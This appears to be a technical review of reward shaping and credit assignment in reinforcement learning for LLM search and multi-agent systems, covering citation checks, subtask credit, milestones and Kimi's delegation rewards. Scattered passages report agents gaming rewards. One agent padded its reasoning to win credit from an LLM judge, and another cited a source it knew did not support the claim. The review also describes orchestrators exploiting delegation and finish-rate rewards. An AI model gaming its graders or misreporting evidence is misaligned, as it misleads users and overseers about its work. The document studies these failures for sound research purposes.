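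Training with the outcome reward improved both models at a 64,000-token limit but left them slightly worse than before at 128,000. Before reinforcement learning, doubling the limit added 7.4 and 8.3 points to the two models' scores. After training with the outcome reward, it added only 0.9 and 1.4 points, and after training with citation checks, it added 3.8 and 4.8. Zhang and colleagues think the outcome reward taught the agents shortcuts that work within a short limit but fail on questions that need careful checking.

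Entity matching had mixed results in this comparison and lowered the larger model's average at 64,000 tokens. In their own tests, Zhao and colleagues had found gains over GRPO of 0.6 to 1.4 points on the same four benchmarks with a 30-billion-parameter model, and 0.6 to 3.9 points with a smaller one.

A second team found a much smaller benefit from citation checks. Luo, Gao and colleagues trained the same two base models on their own questions, again with 64,000 tokens in training and 128,000 in testing. Citation checks raised the average over five benchmarks by 1.3 and 1.8 points for the two models, and BrowseComp scores by 0.3 and 0.1. On the newer of two xbench versions, the checks lowered scores by 2.0 and 2.5 points. The outcome reward improved both models on every benchmark, so its harm with longer contexts did not recur.

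The second team was testing a rival method, so it may not have tuned citation checks as carefully. It also used a different judge and trained for two passes through the data instead of three. Even so, the 8-point gain probably depends a good deal on the set-up.

### Shortcuts in the agents' answers

One training question asks which body took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. The clues lead from a charity that raises money for three health organisations to a city of stone buildings, then to a highway, and finally to the road. The agent trained with the outcome reward worked only on the last few steps. It considered Ottawa and St. Paul as the city and never identified the charity, but it correctly answered "St. Lawrence Parks Commission" after 21 rounds. The agent trained with citation checks took 41 rounds to reach the same answer, but it identified the city as Kingston, Ontario, found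 the charity and cited a page for each step.

The habit can reduce accuracy on harder questions. For one BrowseComp question, the agents had to find the nationality of a journalist whom a spy helped with research for a novel. After 37 rounds, the outcome-trained agent settled on a well-known American columnist without identifying the spy. The other agent identified the spy and her husband, and correctly answered "Australian".

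During training, the agents with the outcome reward made fewer and fewer tool calls, apart from a brief rise. With citation checks, the number fell at first and then kept rising. Zhang and colleagues also compared the larger agents on BrowseComp questions that all of them answered correctly, with about ten checks per question. The agent trained with citation checks passed 5.2 on average, the outcome-trained agent passed 4.0, and the agent before reinforcement learning passed 4.5. Some improvement was likely, since the reward is based on exactly this score, and the agent still left about half of the checks unproven.

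The benefit carried over to writing research reports. On DeepResearch Bench, where a language model grades reports, the larger model scored 42.0 when trained with citation checks, compared with 39.3 when trained with the outcome reward.

### Removing parts of the reward

Zhang and colleagues tested changes to the reward on the smaller model. The table shows average accuracy on the same four benchmarks at 128,000 tokens.

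| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full citation reward | 36.6 |
| No requirement to name hidden entities | 34.3 |
| No connection to the answer required | 31.9 |
| Rubric credit for wrong answers too | 27.1 |
| Outcome reward only | 28.7 |

The connection rule matters more than the naming rule. Without the connection rule, the agents learned to find entities that satisfied single statements but had nothing to do with the answer. The experiments did not remove only the citation requirement, so they don't show how much the citations contribute.

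The average was 36.6% with a shaping weight of α = 0.3, but only 30.8% at 0.1 and 32.4% at 0.5. On BrowseComp, a weight of 0.1 did worse than no rubric credit, which suggests that differences of a point or two are mostly noise.

Giving credit to wrong answers hurt performance the most, leaving the agent worse than it was before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to groups with few correct answers or many rollouts that earned 0 for exceeding the length limit. In such a group, a small reward can give a wrong answer a large advantage, as it can with InfoFlow's weighted sum. *CoEvoKG* (2026) also restricts its evidence reward to correct answers.

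Crediting evidence in failed rollouts doesn't always do harm, though. Luo, Gao and colleagues reward the individual steps that first find a piece of evidence, even if the final answer is wrong. In their comparison, this beat citation checks by 3.7 and 1.8 points on average. Xu and colleagues more cautiously reduce the penalty for such steps in a failed rollout but never turn it into a reward. Neither method credits a whole failed rollout for one good search.

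### Errors by the judge

Zhang and colleagues had a person review the judge's decisions on ten rollouts. The judge was right about 97.7% of 128 entities and 95.1% of 164 support decisions. If errors were independent, the judge would get all ten checks on a typical question right only about 60% of the time. The connection rule can also magnify a single error. If the judge wrongly rejects the statement that Collins defined the sensation novel, checks 3, 4 and 5 lose their link to the answer, and the rubric score falls from 1 to 0.2.

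Those ten rollouts came from an agent that had not yet trained against the judge. Training rewards whatever the judge accepts, even when the judge is wrong. Zhao and colleagues saw this when they tried using a language model to match entities. The agent padded its reasoning with plausible phrases, and the judge gave it partial credit for entities it had not named. They switched to exact text matching, which is harder to exploit but misses alternative spellings. Adding five to ten variants of each name raised three of four benchmark scores by 0.3 to 0.7 points.

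The successful answer about the spy also has a weak citation. According to the question, her husband blew his cover to a group of foreign officers. The agent noted in its reasoning that its source described a former acquaintance instead, then added "but we can cite that".

A more expensive judge may not solve the problem. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 624 pairs of claims and citations, many of which they had deliberately altered. For factual support, the models' F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted citations that are good with the share of good citations accepted, ranged from 0.65 to 0.75 out of 1. The confidence intervals overlapped, although the most expensive judge cost about 49 times as much as the cheapest. Judges with similar scores also accepted bad citations at different rates,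 and an agent could learn to exploit that error.

### The price of checking

Exact text matching takes almost no compute. Citation checks need two further judge calls per rollout, one to extract names and one to read the cited pages. Zhang and colleagues' training schedule has about 54,000 rollouts per model, so checking them all would take about 107,000 extra calls. Skipping the checks on rollouts with wrong answers would change the reward, because the formula divides by the best rubric score in the whole group. The agents also search for longer, so each rollout takes more compute.

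### Several ways to reach an answer

Different searches can lead to the same answer, and a question may fit more than one set of intermediate entities. Entity matching gives credit only for the names on its list, while citation checks accept any name that the cited pages support, even if it differs from the one used to build the question. Xu and colleagues say their evidence graph does not contain every valid path, whereas *ABSeeker* (2026) assumes that a question's constraints and its answer define only one valid path.

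Citation checks let an agent take different routes to an answer, but every route must end with evidence for every statement in the question. An agent that searches for "novel-with-a-secret" might find one reliable page that names the sensation novel. If another rollout satisfied all five checks, this agent would earn only 0.76, even though further searches might add little certainty. Those searches could prevent a wrong answer on a question where several genres fit the first clue.

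## Separate credit for each subtask

InfoFlow and the citation-aware reward both give the whole rollout a single number, so two agents that fail in different ways can receive the same reward. In September 2026, Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues at the freelancing company Upwork published *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*. Their method, RLDS, instead gives an agent separate credit for each skill a task requires.

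InfoFlow adds partial credit to the outcome reward, whereas RLDS divides the reward a rollout has already earned among its subtasks. Under RLDS, an agent therefore can't raise its total reward just by completing sub-goals, but if the total is 0, every subtask gets 0 too.

### A fixed list of skills

Before training, the designers list the subtasks for each type of task and give each one a weight. In FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid without stepping on a hole, the subtasks are planning a path (0.35), recognising holes (0.25), tracking its position (0.15), detecting dead ends (0.15) and avoiding moves off the grid (0.10). These are skills rather than specific results such as "Wilkie Collins". The same list covers every FrozenLake map, whereas in MiRA a teacher model writes new milestones for each task.

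After each rollout, the policy grades its own attempt. It gives each subtask a grade from 1 (critical failure) to 5 (excellent) and names a pivot, the turn that mattered most for that subtask. After a success, this is the earliest turn on which the success depended. After a failure, it is the earliest turn at which the skill broke down. If rollout *i* has total reward *R*ᵢ and grade *g*ᵢₖ for subtask *k*, the subtask's share is

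$$r_{i,k} = R_i\,\frac{g_{i,k}-1}{\sum_j (g_{i,j}-1)}$$

If every grade is 1, the subtasks share the reward equally. A subtask's advantage is its share minus the group's average share for that subtask.

The policy also reflects on up to three of the worst failures and tries again from a turn it chooses. These retries join the original six rollouts in the group.

### Three rollouts with the same reward

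ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, gives partial credit. Suppose three rollouts each earn 0.4, and the subtask list has only two entries, gathering objects and scientific reasoning.

| Rollout | Grades | Gathering: share | Advantage | Reasoning: share | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right objects, wrong conclusion | 5 and 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Middling at both | 3 and 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
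| Wrong objects, sound reasoning | 1 and 5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Under GRPO, all three advantages would be zero. Adding up the subtask advantages with equal weights would also give 0 for every rollout here. For *K* subtasks, this sum is always (*R*ᵢ − mean(*R*))/*K*, which is proportional to GRPO's advantage before normalisation.

RLDS avoids this by applying each subtask's advantage to a different part of the rollout. It multiplies each advantage by a bell curve centred on that subtask's pivot, with a standard deviation of one turn and an average height of 1 over the rollout. Suppose the agent with the right objects and the wrong conclusion took ten turns of equal length, with pivots at turn 3 for gathering and turn 8 for reasoning. The curve is about 4.0 high at the pivot, 2.4 one turn away and 0.5 two turns away. With weights of 0.5, turn 3 gets 0.5 × 0.2 × 4.0, or 0.40, and turn 8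 gets −0.40. RLDS then divides both by the standard deviation of the weighted sums across the training batch. The average advantage over the rollout is still zero, but training now encourages the gathering and discourages the faulty conclusion.

If both pivots fell on the same turn, the two amounts would cancel. Terzolo and colleagues warn that this tends to happen with general skills such as "reasoning" and "tool use", and they recommend subtasks that follow the stages of a task instead. In ScienceWorld, the average pivots range from about turn 2 for breaking down the goal to about turn 13 for the skills that come last.

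### How grading errors mislead training

The 4-billion-parameter model being trained also does the grading, and Terzolo and colleagues do not report checking its grades against human ones. If it swapped the two grades for the agent that gathered the right objects but reached the wrong conclusion, training would discourage the gathering and reinforce the wrong conclusion just as strongly. If the grader places the pivot three turns too late, the turn that decided the result gets about a ninetieth of the credit it should have had.

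Even accurate grades can lead to misleading rewards, because the subtasks split a fixed total. Suppose two rollouts each earn 0.4 and get a 3 for reasoning, but the first gets a 5 for gathering and the second gets a 3. The first rollout's share for reasoning is 0.13, against 0.20 for the second. Training then discourages the first rollout's reasoning, although the grader gave both the same reasoning grade.

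Terzolo and colleagues argue that fixing the total reward removes the policy's incentive to grade itself generously. This holds only if the subtasks have equal weights. In FrozenLake, a success adds 0.35 to the weighted sum if all its reward goes to path planning, but only 0.10 if all of it goes to avoiding moves off the grid. An agent could gain by writing reasoning that leads the grader to credit its path planning.

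FrozenLake's reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so a failed rollout has no reward to divide among its subtasks. Whatever the grades, every subtask in a failed rollout gets a zero or negative advantage. An agent that recognised every hole but ran out of turns can still be penalised for recognising holes. The grader can only influence which subtasks are penalised. If all the original rollouts fail, the group gives no training signal unless a retry succeeds.

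### Results on four tasks

The table compares RLDS with plain GRPO. HotpotQA gives partial marks for overlapping words, and DeepResearch consists of long reports that another language model grades against a rubric.

| Task | Turn limit | Change in reward (%) | Change in time per training step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 30 | +26.7 ± 4.8 | −11 |
| FrozenLake | 10 | +11.7 ± 3.8 | +139 |
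| HotpotQA | 5 | +1.9 ± 5.1 | +126 |
| DeepResearch | 10 | +0.7 ± 1.7 | +64 |

The gain on ScienceWorld is 11.5 points, which implies that the average reward rose from about 43% to 55% of the maximum. The gain on FrozenLake is 9.8 points, which implies a rise from about 84% to 94%. Terzolo and colleagues expected separate credit to help most when skills vary within a group and their pivots lie far apart, and the results fit this. Training on ScienceWorld was also faster, because a retry repeats only the end of a long rollout.

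Comparing RLDS with plain GRPO is a weak test of subtask credit, because RLDS also adds retries and extra training on the successful ones. A second baseline includes the retries but uses ordinary GRPO advantages. Terzolo and colleagues plot its scores, but their text and tables report RLDS's gains only over plain GRPO. They also do not test the effect of removing the shares, weights and pivots one at a time. The error margins account for the choice of test tasks but not for variation between training runs.

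Redistribution also can't fix a reward that an agent can exploit. ScienceWorld's partial credit lets an agent earn points on a conductivity task by selecting an object and moving it to a box, without testing whether it conducts electricity. Terzolo and colleagues therefore cut the reward to a quarter of its value when an agent earns at least half the points on such a task without performing an experiment.

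### Milestones found in successful rollouts

Terzolo and colleagues needed several attempts per task to write a good list. In *MileGPO*, Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026) look for milestones in the rollouts instead. Their agent makes eight attempts at a task, and the method merges them into a graph in which identical observations become one state. They tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

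MileGPO builds on GraphGPO, which gives a step more credit the closer it ends to a successful final state. A step that reaches success earns 10, one that ends one step away earns 2, and one that ends two steps away earns 0.4. Many actions tie under this rule. Among pairs of different actions that rollouts took from the same state, 54% received equal credit in ALFWorld and 73% in WebShop.

To break the ties, MileGPO treats the states that successful rollouts visited as possible milestones. A state's score is the sum of how far its visitors' success rate exceeds the group's, the share of successful rollouts that visited it, and a smaller amount for how well connected it is. If four of eight rollouts succeed, a state visited by three successes and one failure scores 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 before the connection term. The starting room also scores 1 because every successful rollout passed through it,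 even though being there doesn't predict whether the agent will succeed.

A further test for progress therefore checks whether the step into a state shortened the distance to success, whether rollouts that visited the state succeeded unusually often, and whether that step failed more often than other actions from the previous state. In ALFWorld, MileGPO drops any milestone without positive progress, which removes the starting room unless an agent returns to it. It also raises a milestone's score if the action leading there succeeded more often than the alternatives. If three of four rollouts that went to the fridge succeeded, against one of four that went to the cabinet, the success rates differ by 0.5.

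This is still a correlation, as one of the paper's examples shows. Two agents had to buy a youth-fit shirt for less than $40. One searched in the right price range and the other searched from $40 to $50, and MileGPO gave the correct search a higher milestone score. But both searches listed the same shirt at $16.99, and both agents chose it. The agent that failed apparently went wrong later, when it bought the shirt without selecting the youth fit. Comparing success rates from the same starting page would also rank the correct search higher.

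MileGPO adds credit for milestones, rather than only redistributing the outcome reward. A step towards a milestone earns a bonus even in a failed rollout, and a step away from one carries no penalty. The same asymmetry led the bicycle agent to ride in circles, but MileGPO caps the bonus, and the outcome still contributes to every action's advantage. All the milestones come from successful rollouts, so a group with no successes has no milestones. In that case, MileGPO can at most discourage the agent from returning to places that the failed rollouts kept revisiting.

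The ablation adds the parts in turn to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table shows success rates in percent, with unfamiliar tasks for ALFWorld.

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO, no milestones | 91.5 | 74.8 |
| Milestones, all with equal weight | 89.7 | 73.8 |
| Milestones weighted by score | 90.9 | 77.2 |
| With tests for progress and alternatives | 94.6 | 78.6 |

Rewarding every possible milestone equally did slightly worse than using none. The full method's lead on ALFWorld is about four of 134 tasks, with one training run per version. Its 3.8-point gain on WebShop may only reflect a weaker reproduction of GraphGPO, whose originally published score was 78.7%.

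### Sub-goals that the agent states itself

In *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes its own sub-goals. Every turn, it chooses whether to keep its sub-goal or switch to a new one, states the sub-goal, and then acts. One agent, asked to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet, kept the sub-goal "find and cool a cup" while it searched three countertops, and switched once it had the cup.

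No reward depends on what the sub-goal is or whether the agent completes it. HiPER uses PPO's value network to judge a sub-goal by what happened while it was active. Without discounting, the simplest version of its advantage is

$$A_k = r_k + V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k)$$

Here *r*ₖ is the reward earned during sub-goal *k*, and *V* is the estimated value when the agent chooses a sub-goal. Suppose success is worth 1 and the estimates are 0.4 when the agent starts looking for a cup, 0.6 when it starts cooling it and 0.5 when it heads for the cabinet. If the agent then succeeds, the three sub-goals receive credit of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5. The total is 0.6, which is the outcome minus the initial estimate, so this part of HiPER only redistributes outcome credit. A similar calculation inside each segment assigns credit to individual actions, much as turn-level credit does in progressive point matching.

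HiPER also changes the reward itself, by deducting a small amount whenever the agent keeps its sub-goal. Peng and colleagues introduced this penalty to stop agents from following one sub-goal for a whole rollout. The penalty is essential to the ALFWorld results in the table, which are for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary prompt | 68.2 |
| PPO, prompt to state sub-goals | 81.3 |
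| HiPER, no penalty for keeping a sub-goal | 76.6 |
| HiPER, penalty of 0.3 | 95.3 |

Asking the agent to state sub-goals raised PPO's success rate by 13 points without changing how PPO assigned credit. HiPER, which assigns separate credit to sub-goals and actions, did worse than PPO with the same prompt until Peng and colleagues added the penalty. Its success rate was above 90% at every penalty they tried from 0.1 to 0.5. HiPER's 14-point lead over PPO therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of separate credit, and a fair comparison would also give PPO the penalty.

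An agent can avoid the penalty by changing its sub-goal every turn. A rollout can last 50 turns, and keeping one sub-goal throughout would incur a total penalty of 14.7 before discounting, more than the 10 earned for success. Peng and colleagues found that switching settled down after an early period of exploration. But Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, retrained HiPER with a smaller model and found that it replaced a sub-goal after a single turn on 55% of ALFWorld turns and 60% of WebShop turns. HiPER's penalty may have contributed to this frequent switching.

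Hamidi and colleagues lowered the advantage assigned to switching sub-goals too soon or keeping one too long, but left the reward unchanged. The success rate rose from 83.3% to 91.4% on ALFWorld and from 61.4% to 69.3% on WebShop, averaged over three training runs. The ALFWorld gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 16.0 points.

### Training on milestones without the outcome

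*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests replacing outcome credit entirely with milestone credit. The paper's system, BEACON, uses hand-written rules to detect milestones such as picking up an object. It rewards every step that leads to a milestone, with larger rewards for steps closer to the milestone, and combines this with GRPO's outcome advantage. The table shows success rates in percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

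| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome and milestone credit | 91.4 | 75.6 |
| Outcome credit only (GRPO) | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| Milestone credit only | 23.4 | 67.9 |
| Outcome credit, random steps as milestones | 74.2 | 57.6 |

Random milestones barely improved on GRPO, so the gain depends on choosing meaningful ones. With milestone credit alone, the success rate on ALFWorld collapsed. Wang, Yan and colleagues explain that the agent can learn actions that reach a milestone but later make the task fail.

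The formula suggests another cause. BEACON compares each rollout only with others that reached the same milestone, so their milestone advantages average to zero. An agent gets credit for reaching a milestone in fewer steps than the others, but little or no net credit for reaching it. Only the outcome advantage favours the rollouts that go on to finish. In WebShop, where the milestones are pages on the way to the right product, milestone credit alone did better than outcome credit alone.

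## Temporary rewards for delegation in Kimi's agent swarm

An agent can also split a task among other agents that work at the same time. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, trained Kimi K2.5 to do this and described the method in a technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Early in training, the agent earned extra rewards for delegating. Moonshot then reduced these rewards to zero, much as GlobalRAG's planning rewards fade out.

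K2.5 has about a trillion parameters. In Moonshot's Agent Swarm, a main agent called the orchestrator divides a task, starts up to 100 sub-agents and combines their results. If a user wants the recording date and drummer for each of 20 Stan Kenton albums, the orchestrator could give four albums to each of five sub-agents. Each sub-agent returns only its findings, so the orchestrator's context doesn't fill up with the pages they read.

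Training updates only the orchestrator. The sub-agents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and their findings are treated like search results. Moonshot chose this design because the final answer is a poor measure of how well each sub-agent did. The table of albums can be wrong even if four of the five sub-agents made no mistakes.

### One reward for starting sub-agents and one for finishing

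The method is called parallel-agent reinforcement learning, or PARL. Its reward for a rollout is

$$r_{\text{PARL}} = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term measures how well the agent did the task. The other two are very general sub-goal rewards, with shaping weights λ₁ and λ₂.

The orchestrator earns a reward, *r*_parallel, for starting sub-agents. Moonshot added this reward to prevent serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself. Delegation probably works badly at first, because the orchestrator writes vague instructions and combines the results poorly. If training then makes delegation rare, the orchestrator gets few chances to improve at it.

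If this were the only term, the orchestrator could exploit it by starting 100 sub-agents and giving them nothing useful to do, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The second term, *r*_finish, therefore depends on the share of sub-agents that complete their subtasks.

The finish-rate term can also be exploited. An orchestrator that asks a single sub-agent to spell "Kenton" has a finish rate of 100%. With both terms, it can earn more reward by assigning many such trivial subtasks. The finish rate measures whether the sub-agents completed what the orchestrator asked, not whether the user's task required it. The main text of *Kimi K2.5* does not specify the exact formulas for the two terms or how the system decides that a subtask is complete, so it is unclear how easily an orchestrator could exploit them.

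### Three settings of the weights

The table compares three ways to handle the album task early in training. All the numbers are invented, and both weights equal λ.

| Behaviour | Success rate | Parallel score | Finish score | Reward at λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gives five sub-agents four albums each | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
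| Gives many sub-agents trivial jobs | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.05 |

With no extra reward, the orchestrator earns the most by working alone. At a weight of 0.2, the sensible split earns the most, and at 0.5, delegating trivial jobs does. The highest-earning behaviour changes at weights of about 0.09 and 0.39.

At λ = 0.2, the extra reward keeps the orchestrator practising the sensible split before it helps. If practice raises the split's success rate to 70%, splitting becomes the best choice even without the extra reward (λ = 0). If the success rate stays at 40%, the orchestrator should go back to working alone, and removing the reward lets it do so.

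Gradually reducing the weight on the extra rewards works only if the size of the weight affects training. An example is a group of four failed rollouts: two by an orchestrator working alone, one with the sensible split and one with trivial jobs. Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the weight cancels, as it does in InfoFlow, and the rollout with trivial jobs has an advantage of 1.46 at any positive weight. The extra rewards would keep their full effect on such groups until the weight reached exactly zero. K2.5's training subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The same rollout's advantage is then about 0.25 at a weight of λ = 0.2 and 0.001 at λ = 0.001, so the influence of the extra rewards fades smoothly.

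### Counting only the longest branch

Moonshot also encouraged delegation by changing how it counts an agent's steps. A rollout has a series of stages, and in each one the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of sub-agents. If *S*_main is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage *t*, and *S*_sub,i is the number that sub-agent *i* takes, the rollout's critical steps are

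$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t} \Big(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Big)$$

If each of the 20 albums takes five steps, an agent working alone needs 100 steps. Five sub-agents working in parallel on four albums each finish in 21 steps, including one step to start them. If one sub-agent gets 16 albums and the other four get one each, they finish in 81.

When critical steps are limited, an orchestrator may have to delegate to finish a task. Moonshot also chose training tasks that are hard to complete one step at a time, such as searches across many sources. The task reward therefore favours delegation in this training even without the two extra terms.

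### What remains after the rewards are gone

Once both weights are zero, the reward depends only on the task. The orchestrator then gains nothing from starting sub-agents unless they improve the result, and the policy with the highest reward is the one that performs best. This holds whatever form the earlier rewards took, whereas potential-based shaping must meet the conditions of the 1999 theorem. However, the guarantee does not apply before the weights reach zero.

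It also doesn't guarantee that training finds the best policy, because training continues from an orchestrator that the earlier rewards shaped. If that orchestrator delegates every task, none of its rollouts show how well it would have done alone.

Harmless but wasteful habits are also likely to persist. The orchestrator might start ten more sub-agents to recheck one album each. If they finish in five steps while the others need 20, the critical steps stay at 21. If the answer also stays the same, rollouts with and without the extra sub-agents earn the same reward, so training doesn't discourage starting them. A harmful habit should weaken, but how far depends on how long training continues after the weights reach zero. The report's main text doesn't give the starting weights or the schedule.

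### Published gains from the swarm

Moonshot compared K2.5 as a single agent with the full swarm on benchmarks including WideSearch and Swarm Bench. WideSearch tests broad information gathering and gives partial marks for each item in a table. Swarm Bench is Moonshot's own set of large tasks, such as downloading many files or reading more than 100 documents.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
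|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Swarm Bench | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The swarm also reached given scores on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster.

Much of the 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp may come from keeping the context short. A single agent that discards its history when the context fills up scores 74.9, only 3.5 points below the swarm. That gap is about two standard errors if the two results came from separate samples of questions. The swarm can also do far more work in total. According to the Kimi website, the orchestrator was limited to 15 steps on BrowseComp, but each sub-agent could take up to 100.

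These results show what the swarm adds to a trained model. To measure what the extra rewards contributed, Moonshot would have to train another orchestrator on the same tasks, with the same step limit, using only the task reward. Training one with constant weights on the extra rewards would show whether fading them out matters. The main text reports neither experiment. It shows accuracy and the number of parallel sub-agents rising together during training. If parallelism kept rising while the weights fell, the task reward was probably sustaining it, but the published curves don't include the weights.

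There is little other public evidence. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI and Anthropic have described how their coding products run agents in parallel, but not whether they use reinforcement learning to train the coordination.

According to Kimi's help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, Moonshot also used PARL to train the swarm of its next model, Kimi K2.6, which can use up to 300 sub-agents. Kimi (2026) announced K3 in July without mentioning PARL or rewards for delegation, and left the details of training to a later technical report. One example in the announcement is an analysis of gravitational waves by more than 20 sub-agents, so K3 can still delegate. But K3 scored 90.4 on BrowseComp, well above the K2.5 swarm, with a million-token context and no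 context management. The announcement doesn't mention a swarm for this score. If K3 worked alone, a larger context and a better model replaced much of what delegation did for K2.5 on this benchmark.

### Learning to delegate from the outcome

*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced LEAD-RL in November. LEAD-RL uses only an outcome reward, with no extra reward for delegating, finishing subtasks or saving steps. The orchestrator and its sub-agents are the same model with different instructions, and both learn.

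The method therefore has to divide credit among the sub-agents, the problem that Moonshot avoided by freezing them. A language-model judge labels each sub-agent's report helpful, neutral or harmful. It sees the correct answer and the evidence that the sub-agent found, but not whether the team succeeded. The label then decides whether the sub-agent shares the team's advantage. With one success in a group of four, the sub-agents' advantages are:

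| Label | In the successful rollout | In a failed rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1.73 | 0 |
| Neutral | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Harmful | 0 | −0.58 |

LEAD-RL then divides these values by the number of sub-agents in the rollout whose advantage isn't zero, so that starting more sub-agents doesn't enlarge the update. It also applies a weight that changes during training.

A label can remove credit or blame but can't add either. In a failed rollout, a good label from the judge could therefore spare a sub-agent a penalty but couldn't give it a positive advantage. The drawback is that a group in which every rollout fails still gives no training signal. LEAD-RL therefore needs a model that already succeeds fairly often, and Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned theirs on example rollouts.

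They compared four versions of a model with 124 billion parameters on BrowseComp.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Critical steps per question | Harmful reports (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example rollouts only | 72.5 | 403 | 12.9 |
| Orchestrator only, sub-agents frozen | 70.4 | 422 | 11.2 |
| Both, every agent gets the team's advantage | 71.0 | 323 | 13.8 |
| LEAD-RL | 73.5 | 244 | 9.9 |

LEAD-RL needs 40% fewer critical steps than the fine-tuned model it started from, although no reward depends on the number of critical steps. Wu and colleagues suggest that better reports reduce the need for follow-up searches, but they did not test this explanation.

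The accuracy gains are less certain. LEAD-RL scored 1.0 point higher than the fine-tuned model and 2.5 points higher than shared credit, but the standard error of each difference is about 1.8 points if the versions answered separate samples. Fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning, accounted for 14.5 of the 15.5 points gained over the original model, which scored 58.0% with a swarm.

The version with frozen sub-agents resembles PARL without its extra rewards, and it scored 2.1 points lower after reinforcement learning than before. This is weak evidence that PARL needs those rewards, because the difference could be due to chance, and the model was much smaller than K2.5 and could already delegate before reinforcement learning.

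### Whether parallel sub-agents help

Wu and colleagues also ran several models with and without sub-agents under the same budget. The original version of their model scored 59.0% alone and 58.0% with a swarm. After fine-tuning and LEAD-RL, it scored 66.5% alone and 73.5% with a swarm. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much larger model, gained 7.9 points from the swarm without this training. A model apparently has to be either strong or trained to delegate for a swarm to improve its search results.

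Starting more sub-agents doesn't guarantee faster or more accurate work. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems, including file downloads, fault diagnosis and long surveys. Kimi K2.5 kept the most sub-agents running at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved more time with slightly fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. K2.5's average accuracy was 32.8%, ninth of the ten, and it scored only 12.1% on wide search, the kind of task Moonshot had trained it for.

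This pattern could be a lasting effect of the reward for starting sub-agents, but there are other explanations. Qwen3.5, another open model, also ran an unusually large number of sub-agents. The benchmark doesn't let the orchestrator use tools or solve a task itself, and its sub-agents were different models from the ones K2.5 had trained with.

SwarmBench has only one direct comparison between delegating and working alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 33.1% as an orchestrator and 23.8% as a single agent, and delegation improved six of its eight scores. But the orchestrator could choose other models as sub-agents, so part of the gain may come from those models' abilities.

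The benefit is smaller when agents write software, where the parts have to fit together. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had OpenAI's Codex build whole programs with and without permission to use sub-agents, on 30 tasks drawn at random from each of two benchmarks. Sub-agents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points and multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8. At equal cost, a single agent did at least as well.

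Sub-agents helped more on hard tasks, but often for a reason that had little to do with dividing the work. One task was to rebuild a database tool, using the original program as a reference. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped when its program passed 47% of the hidden tests, but with sub-agents it reached 77%. When Lyu and colleagues added one sentence telling the single agent to examine the original program thoroughly first, it reached 75% at a fraction of the cost, which suggests that the sub-agents helped mainly by checking more.

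The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and sub-agents added only 2 points. A permanent reward for starting sub-agents would encourage an orchestrator to keep delegating even after such an improvement.

Lyu and colleagues also removed the effect of stopping early by making agents continue for up to 20 hours on three hard tasks. The version with sub-agents eventually overtook the single agent at equal cost, except where its code broke. Part of the difference came from the single agent's long conversation, in which it kept making small edits with little improvement. On all three tasks, a series of single agents that each started with an empty conversation made faster early progress than the agent that kept its conversation. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the series also finished clearly ahead on one of the tasks.
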